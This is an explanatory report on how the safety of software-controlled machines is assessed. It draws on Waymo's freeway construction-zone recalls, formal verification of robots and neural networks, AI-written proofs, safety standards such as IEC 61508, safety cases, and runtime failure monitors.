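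### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone fault returned after two rounds of corrective measures. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures to improve how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. One passenger told CBS News that police chased his car and that he expected to die.

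NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, part of the problem was how the software weighed two sensible aims against each other.

All 13 events happened on three days. Every car runs much the same software, so a row of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. Human drivers' mistakes vary more, so seven of them are unlikely to take the same wrong turn for the same reason unless the signs are very poor. The 13 events are therefore closer to three independent results.

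The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo updated the software to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it may be inside one. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. It started the updates on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

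It is less clear what changed between then and October. The amended filing stops at 2 July, and press accounts of the November recalls mention only one later change, the update for hand signals. But Waymo's cars routinely receive the latest software release, so the software they were running in October probably differed from the June version. Either the June update left part of the original fault in place or a later release introduced a similar one, and nothing published so far shows which.

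*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its freeway operation, but three more entries followed on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 events.

These 11 events happened over 40 days. In the spring there were 13 in 38 days, with a slightly smaller fleet and restrictions on freeway driving for part of the time. The similar counts do not show whether the June update helped, because that depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

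Two of the autumn incidents attracted the most attention. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had found that the incursions recurred after Waymo took corrective action following the May events. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

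*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is fair when measured by distance, since the fleet entered a closed lane about once in a million miles, even if it still drove only two million miles a week. But the department had good reason to look at recurrence instead, because Waymo had told the regulator in July that it had a remedy, and the same kind of event happened again within about three months. California will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

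### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Over the same period, Waymo published figures indicating that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. In December 2025, it reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. By November 2026, it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo calculated these figures itself, against human benchmarks it considers statistically comparable. NPR reports that separate analyses by the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, neither of which is a regulator, support the claim that the cars are safer.

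The difference in injuries is almost certainly too large to be luck. RAND's figure for human drivers was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 82 per cent fewer would be about 14. A count of 14 is plausible if the true average is anywhere between about 8 and 23, and even 23 is less than a third of 77. A bigger worry is that RAND's figure may be an unsuitable benchmark, because it covers all American roads in 2013, while Waymo drives in particular cities and chooses its conditions.

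For assessing deaths, 100 million miles is far too few, since RAND's calculation requires 275 million without a death. The miles also come from many successive versions of the software, so they are better evidence of how well Waymo develops and supervises its cars in general than of how well the current release drives. They are weak evidence about freeways because Waymo expanded its freeway driving only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

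A self-driving car with known faults can still injure fewer people than human drivers, who drink, get tired and look at their phones. A robotaxi does none of these things. Suppose that human drivers injure 77 people per 100 million miles, and that over the same distance a robotaxi injures nine in the ways that humans do and another five by driving into closed lanes. Its total of 14 is 82 per cent lower than the human figure. The closed-lane fault causes more than a third of the robotaxi's injuries, so it is well worth fixing. But taking the cars off the road until the fix is ready would raise the number of injuries if human drivers replaced them. Keeping the cars off freeways but on city streets avoids most of that trade-off, provided that the fault occurs only on freeways.

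However, those five injuries would mostly be to road workers, who might be less safe than before, while passengers and pedestrians elsewhere were safer. Because the failures come in clusters, several cars might also enter the same construction site within minutes. A regulator can reasonably object to these risks even if total injuries fall.

A crash does not always reveal a software fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB investigators, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before the collision. The child had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital by ambulance. NHTSA opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). To call this a software fault, the investigators would need a specification for how slowly a car should pass a school when children might step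 out, which test records cannot supply.

### Faults that never reach the record

Recalls and inquiries cover only the faults that escaped testing. Waymo's school-bus filing would be the same whether its engineers had found and fixed two other faults or 1,000 before the August 2025 release. These cases therefore prove that testing can miss serious faults, but nobody can use them to calculate what share it catches. Collections of famous accidents are also biased toward faults with severe consequences, because people investigate thoroughly when somebody dies or a rocket explodes, but rarely when a fault wastes a few minutes of a machine's time.

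The number of recalls is also a poor guide to how faulty a system is. Waymo's recall of May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and its recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488. A larger fleet meets rare situations more often, so the same software would produce more reports. The threshold for a recall also varies, so a company that recalls its product readily may well look worse than one that waits for an injury. Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads after a single event with nobody on board, whereas its school-bus recall followed at least 12 citations. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists still earlier recalls, over the movement of a towed vehicle and the detection of poles.

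The filings also contain little information about why the software behaved as it did. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere in the form. Outside researchers therefore cannot tell how many of these faults come from rules that programmers wrote and how many from behaviour the software learned from data.

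Which faults are reported depends on who is watching. Waymo owns all its cars and monitors them remotely, so it can find a violation that nobody reported. Even so, media reports prompted the first federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a car driving round a bus. By December 2025, Austin's schools had documented 20 violations and Atlanta's six. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. If one city's buses carry more cameras than another's, the same software will seem to break the law more often there. A restaurant robot that drives too close to a toddler in an empty corner of the room may leave no record unless a parent sees it.

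## Can mathematical proof remove the faults that tests miss?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the software meets its specification for all the inputs covered. A test shows what the software did in one run, but a proof can cover every run, including those nobody thought to test, as long as the mathematics describes the software and its surroundings correctly.

### One condition that every step preserves

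Suppose the restaurant robot drives straight towards a wall at up to 0.8 metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.32 metres to stop from top speed. Every 50 milliseconds, the controller reads the distance to the wall. If the distance is at least 0.36 metres, the robot drives on, and otherwise it brakes to a halt. The safety property is that the robot never touches the wall while it is moving.

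"It has not touched the wall yet" is too weak a starting point for a proof, because a robot one centimetre away at full speed also satisfies it. A stronger condition works: the distance to the wall is at least the distance the robot needs to stop. It holds at the start, when the robot is standing still and needs no distance at all. After that, each control cycle falls into one of two cases:

- The wall is at least 0.36 metres away. The robot covers at most 0.04 metres in the cycle, which leaves at least 0.32 metres, enough to stop from top speed.
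- The wall is closer, so the robot brakes. Each centimetre it travels brings the wall a centimetre nearer but also shortens the remaining stopping distance by a centimetre, so there is still enough room.

Each cycle preserves the condition that the robot has enough room to stop before the wall, so if the condition holds at the start, it holds after every cycle. Mathematicians call such a condition an invariant. A moving robot always needs some distance to stop, so it can never be at the wall while it is still moving.

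These two cases cover every starting distance, every permitted speed and every length of drive. Running 3,000 test approaches without a failure would only put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. If a programmer typed 0.359 instead of 0.36, a robot starting from random distances would touch the wall in about one approach out of 40, at less than 5 centimetres per second, and testers might overlook the contact. The proof would fail immediately, because 0.359 − 0.04 leaves only 0.319 metres.

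### A surgical robot's invisible walls

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applies this kind of reasoning to a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the safe region with flat virtual boundaries. The tool should move freely in the middle of the region, meet growing resistance near a boundary and stop at the boundary. The robot's developers had tested it on a cadaver.

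Near each boundary, the control algorithm subtracted part of the tool's movement towards that boundary, correcting for one boundary after another. But two boundaries that meet at an acute angle partly face each other, so pushing the tool away from one also pushes it towards the other. The developers had noticed something irregular at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered. When the researchers tried to prove the algorithm safe using KeYmaeraD, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical movement, they found a counterexample in which the correction for one boundary pushed the tool through the other.

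The researchers' new algorithm multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a factor instead of subtracting from it, so a second correction can slow the tool further but cannot undo the first. The robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and in that time a fast tool could cross the entire slow zone, so the algorithm also calculates where the tool will be at the end of the cycle. The researchers proved that the tool stays inside any number of boundaries at any angles, whereas a cadaver test can try only a few arrangements. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

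### Tools that look for whole classes of error

Engineers also use sound static analysers, which automatically check source code for particular kinds of error. These tools cover all possible executions of a program by tracking the range of values each variable could take. If a robot's speed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and the program divides by it, the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. Some warnings are false alarms, but a program that produces no warnings has no errors of the kinds the tool covers.

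In 2003, the French analyser Astrée showed that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or access beyond the end of a list. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. It did not check whether the software moves the right flap.

The analyser also relies on the ranges that engineers give it. It would probably have flagged the number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 if they had entered the new rocket's possible speeds. If they had copied the range from Ariane 4, the analyser would have given no warning.

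Trojanek and Eder (2014), in *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms*, rewrote three well-known robot navigation programs in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, so that its tools could check them for run-time errors. One drawback is that proofs can need upkeep. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes SPARK code that he proved correct seven years earlier. The code has not changed, but the latest version of the prover can no longer complete the proof without help. He estimated that repairing the proof would take several days, and eventually gave the job to an AI agent.

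### Two objections

One of Littlewood and Strigini's two objections to relying on proofs was that a proof can be wrong, because a person or the proof software has made a mistake. An assessor who learned that a proof was wrong would still not know how bad the software was, since its failure rate might be anything from very low to very high. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem.

Programs called proof assistants now check each step of a proof with a small piece of code called the kernel. Kernels have faults too. In the summer of 2026, a fault in the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, briefly let through a false disproof of a famous mathematical conjecture, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. But programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must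 rely on machines to check new results* explains, and a fault in one is unlikely to be in another.

The second, more fundamental objection is that a proof is about a formal description of the software and its environment, and the real machine may differ from that description. If the floor is wet and the restaurant robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.64 metres to stop and will hit the wall, even though the proof contains no mistake. The surgical-robot researchers met this problem. They proved their first model safe for a single boundary, but it assumed that the robot responded instantly, and with the real delay the same design was unsafe.

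Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no clear equivalent of strength or stress, so there is no obvious way to add a margin. The robot's braking distance is an exception, because an engineer can add one by assuming worse brakes.

Later studies of verified software support the second objection, but they also show how well proofs work within their limits. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, and its developers proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts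 that the proofs did not cover. They found none in its proved optimisation stages, although they found many in the same kind of stages in other compilers.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
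| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The connecting code, for example, relied on assumptions about the network and file system that did not always hold.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test with a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Another AI agent then attacked the program with 105 million generated inputs, with the proofs removed so that it would not know the code was verified. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program, and it also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which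 had not been verified.

Announcements can make it unclear which parts of a system have been proved correct. SP1 Hypercube is a system for producing mathematical evidence that a computation ran correctly. Its makers announced a project to verify all its core components. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for only certain parts of the system.

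### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove things about a learned controller because it is a fixed calculation, even though it has no lines of code to reason about. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a large table of advice. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

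Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of the five numbers in the specified ranges, far too many to test. They also found an input that violated another property, which restricted how the advice could change after an earlier "weak left".

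Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of neurons that are on (positive) and off (zero), the network is a linear formula. But 300 neurons can form up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating the range of values each neuron's sum can take. If a neuron computes x − y, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, the result is always negative and the neuron is always off. The verifier only has to consider both cases for neurons that could be either on or off.

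These checks originally took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. In July 2026, an international competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Organisers and entrants chose questions that seemed feasible, so this is not the success rate to expect on an arbitrary network.

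The questions show which sizes and properties the tools were attempting:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with simulated flight | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight from states in a given region |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A system that starts in a safe state stays safe |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of situations |
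| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognition for robots | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all of its pixels |

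Proofs for the smallest networks cover whole regions of behaviour, but those for larger networks mostly cover tiny disturbances to a single image. A camera on a moving robot shifts by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre between frames. Even these limited properties can be hard to prove. One image classifier, trained to make verification easier, labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and the winning tool could guarantee the label against tiny changes for 66 per cent. The vision-language-action models that run some robot arms have about 20 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and their properties are much harder to state.

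Rounding can also invalidate these proofs. Many verifiers assume exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to a value of 1 and later subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic the result is 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. If the next layer treats 0 as "no person ahead", a correct proof about the exact network would not hold for the one in the robot. Some tools allow for rounding, but Ladner and colleagues still had to write special rules for inputs so close to the limit that the answer depends on which software runs the network.

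The verifiers contain faults as well. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months by directing Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for nearly all software. The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof script, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

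AI models are well suited to this work because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the model as a tireless, fallible generator of candidates. The checker rejects any wrong candidate and the model tries again, so the result does not depend on trusting the model.

Progress has been quick. In late 2025, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported that general-purpose models could write code and prove that it met a specification in 27 per cent of tasks in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude had written 180 million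 lines of proof for them, more than 4,000 times as many as CompCert needed (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No team of people could have written that many, though the number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty.

The proofs work on the compiled machine code, so they hold even if the compiler changes a program's behaviour. They show that 239 entry points, where other software can pass data to the libraries, never lead to a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computer. The work also revealed faults that years of automated testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input, which random tests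 would rarely try, and more than two gigabytes of memory.

In another project, *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. The models did 97 per cent by themselves. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed almost three years for the whole task. The company sells verification, so its estimate may be generous, but even a tenth of that would be a large saving.

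In both projects, the specification took very little work. "Never crashes" applies to almost any program, and Claude derived the exact statements from existing tests. A translation is correct if it means the same as the original. A robot controller has no ready-made specification of this kind. It could run without ever crashing and still drive the robot down a flight of stairs.

AI can also help write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that studied three existing programs, decided what to prove and produced more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents found real bugs in a drone autopilot. These bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the theorems, because agents that decide what to prove can choose easy or irrelevant theorems.

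An experiment by Anthropic suggests that finding bugs by reasoning about code depends heavily on knowing the rule the code should obey. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs and asked it to find inputs that triggered them. In one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed. When the researchers supplied the rule, this method found all 21 bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the model had to infer the rule from the code, it found eight, probably because faulty code does not reliably show what its programmer intended.

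A specification can also be true but too weak to rule out faults. The main theorem of lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends both reviewing and testing specifications.

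### "Avoid the pedestrian"

No robot can be proved never to touch anyone, because a guest can walk into one that is standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, whose papers on ground robots appear in KeYmaera's *Case Study*, proved the weaker property that the robot has stopped by the time of any collision. Such a proof requires a limit on how fast people move. If a child can run at 3 metres per second, the restaurant robot must start braking when the child is 2.9 metres away, because the robot travels 0.36 metres before it stops, as it did with the wall, and the child covers about 2.55 metres in those 0.85 seconds.

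A robot that followed this rule in a crowded restaurant would rarely leave the kitchen. The engineer could assume that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second, which reduces the distance to about 1.2 metres, but then the proof does not cover running children. A person has to decide which risk is acceptable, because a theorem prover cannot.

The proof also assumes that the robot locates people correctly. If it does this with a camera and a neural network, the engineer needs to prove something like "for every image that contains a person ahead, the network reports a person", but nobody has a mathematical definition of the images that contain a person.

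One way round this is to use a second neural network to define the images. One benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition uses a network that generates camera pictures of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The verifier must show that another network reads the correct distance from every generated picture, to within a margin. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, but only those the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a person in a wheelchair or a child behind a coat, the proof does not apply to them.

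### The probability of perfection

For very simple software, such as the robot's emergency stopping rule, proof may allow an assessor to justify a probability that the software has no faults at all, which testing alone cannot do. This is often called the probability of perfection. If it is 99 per cent, the rule has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however many deliveries the robot makes. A failure-free test record by itself gives only an even chance that the rule will run for as long again without failing.

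*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies this idea to systems where a simple program backs up a complex one. Engineers cannot usually multiply the two programs' failure rates to find the chance that both fail, because both tend to fail in the same difficult situations. But a program without faults works in those situations too. Suppose the robot's main software fails to stop for a person once in 1,000 times, and the simple rule has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault. Even if a faulty rule failed every time the main software did, the chance that both fail on a given occasion would be at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

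The hard part is justifying the 99 per cent. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. A record of similar fault-free programs could help, but by their formula it would take 98 in a row to reach 99 per cent. A machine-checked proof and a test of all four combinations of sensor reports are much stronger evidence for the stopping rule than such a record. They show that the rule stops the robot whenever the laser scanner and the camera both report a person. But the robot will still drive on if the camera misses a child, because the rule specifies a stop only when both sensors report a person.

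## What do developers and regulators rely on besides testing?

Even with a proved stopping rule, the restaurant robot can hit a child whom its camera misses, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety rules for machines already assume that some risk will remain. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which does not require freedom from faults. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a fault in a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, so designers have to plan for faults. Manufacturers must also tell users which risks remain.

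### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, such as the robot's emergency stop. Developers estimate how much harm the machine would do without the function, and how much is tolerable. If the robot would hit somebody once in 10,000 hours without the emergency stop, and the tolerable rate is once in 2 million hours, the stop must not fail in more than one emergency out of 200. This puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which covers functions that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 times they are needed. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day could hit about two people a year and still meet the target.

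An annex to the standard lists how many hours without a failure a developer would need to support a claim to each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures. These are for functions in constant use, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
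|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | one in 100,000 to 1 million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | one in 1 million to 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | one in 10 million to 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | one in 100 million to 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

The annex applies the zero-failure bound to the strict end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, which makes every figure a tenth as large.

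Developers rarely supply such evidence, because the annex is only guidance. The standard recommends development methods for each level but does not require developers to demonstrate the software's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity, and know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated the rate adequately. For software, a SIL 3 label is therefore better evidence of how carefully a team worked than of how often the software fails.

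Other standards treat testing differently:

- **DO-178C (aircraft software):** Developers test the software against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran. Meeting a software level does not imply any particular failure rate.
- **ISO 10218:2025 (industrial robots):** Safety functions such as protective stops must reach a stated reliability, and the installer has to check them in the finished workplace. If people may touch the robot, this includes measuring how hard it presses on them.
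- **ISO 21448 (road vehicles):** This standard covers harm without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers test the dangerous situations they know about and must show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.
- **UL 4600 (self-driving vehicles):** There is no required number of test miles. Developers must justify their testing in a safety case and update it with data from the road.

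### "Proven in use"

Some developers want to reuse old software in a new product and offer its past record as evidence, which engineers call a "proven in use" claim. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a company that wants to use an existing operating system in a SIL 3 function. It has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than their table requires. They argue that the claim will generally fail, because it depends on strict conditions:

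- **The same use.** The new inputs must have the same distribution as the old ones. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never arose in the old use but occasionally arises in the new one, the software will fail despite its record.
- **No hidden dependence on the environment.** The developers of one program assured assessors that it did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.
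- **Complete records.** Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure concealed.

Confidence from past use also depends on the software version and hardware staying the same. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* (2014) describes temperature-sensor software that a company moved to a supposedly compatible processor. The new sensor was more sensitive and interrupted the program so often that the program failed about every two weeks. Running ten sensors in a laboratory for a month would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

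Daniels and Tudor object to most software failure statistics, even when they are used carefully. If a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour gives little confidence that one copy will run for two hours.

Littlewood's side of the dispute accepts that software always fails in the same way when the same circumstances recur. But nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so a probability can describe the failures. A test that leaves out leap days does not follow the operational profile, so the leap-day example does not refute this. In practice, though, Ladkin and Littlewood doubt anyone could show that an operating system will receive the same inputs as before. Their method suits functions that start afresh each time, such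 as some reactor protection systems. The robot's stopping rule would qualify if sensor reports in the new restaurant resemble the old ones, because the rule uses only the current reports.

### Machinery and vehicle law

The EU Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation requires a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning to stay within its defined task and space. The manufacturer must also make it possible to log the versions of safety software installed after sale, and to keep each log for five years.

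The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, changed how this law fits with the AI Act by moving machinery to a different section of an annex to the Act. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, this excludes machinery from technical obligations in the AI Act, in favour of rules specific to the sector.

Laws on automated vehicles also set limits on risk. EU rules from 2022 require that fully automated vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and suggest one death per 10 million hours as an indicative target. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures their safety against that of careful and competent human drivers.

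### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the restaurant robot, the main claim might be that it can safely carry food at up to 0.8 metres per second in dining rooms with level floors. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A proof could show that the robot stops in time for anyone it detects, and brake tests on wet tiles could support the proof's assumptions. Staged encounters with people could show how reliably it detects them. An assessor reading the argument may notice that none of the encounters included a wheelchair user, a gap that would be harder to spot in a pile of test reports.

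The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe, so they tend to collect evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, who helped reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents, has made this objection. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which was in effect an unexamined proven-in-use claim.

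Developers can reduce this bias by asking independent assessors to look for reasons the system is unsafe. This helps only if developers cannot replace an assessor who finds one.

### A simple check on a complex controller

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system in use and stops or overrides it. The earlier proof that the restaurant robot never drives into a wall depended on the robot's top speed and when it brakes, but not on how the controller chose a speed. Engineers could let a learned controller drive the robot and put a few lines of verified code between the controller and the wheels. This code would cap every speed command at 0.8 metres per second and brake at the right distance. The proof would then hold for any controller, even after retraining.

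A monitor needs a reliable measurement and a safe way to intervene. Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell whether soup is about to spill. A restaurant robot can usually stop safely, but a car on a freeway cannot always do so. Ariane 5's navigation units shut down as specified while the rocket still needed them.

### Learned failure detectors

Researchers also train failure detectors, because no simple rule can detect when a robot arm is about to drop a glass. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to raise an alarm when a robot policy's internal state suggested that the run was likely to fail. They also trained it on runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to prepare it for new conditions.

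They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The results for two policies on a real arm, averaged over nine sensitivity settings, were:

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (SAFE) | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on the earlier method for both policies. But for π0, raising an alarm on every run would have scored higher than either detector, because about 58 per cent of the runs failed. The main results for the real arm do not report missed failures and false alarms separately. In simulation, the detectors for π0 caught nearly every failure. Judging by the F1 scores, at the least sensitive setting SAFECAST raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of successful runs, compared with 15 per cent for the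 earlier method.

A detector that catches every failure is less useful if its alarm comes too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied failures in the same family of simulated tasks. All 262 failed runs had run out of time, so a detector could identify them perfectly from run length alone.

Researchers saved the simulation at regular points in each run and restarted it from those points, 128,340 times in total, to see what the robot could still have achieved. For one policy, only 34 of 66 failed runs had any point from which continuing or a scripted recovery had a cautiously estimated chance of success of at least 50 per cent. In more than half of the cases that had a point from which the policy could still have succeeded by continuing, every monitor raised its alarm after the last such point.

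A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress missed 12 per cent of that policy's failures and 48 per cent of another's. It interrupted about 7 per cent of each policy's successful runs. Researchers set a learned detector for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but its rate on new tasks was 26.5 per cent.

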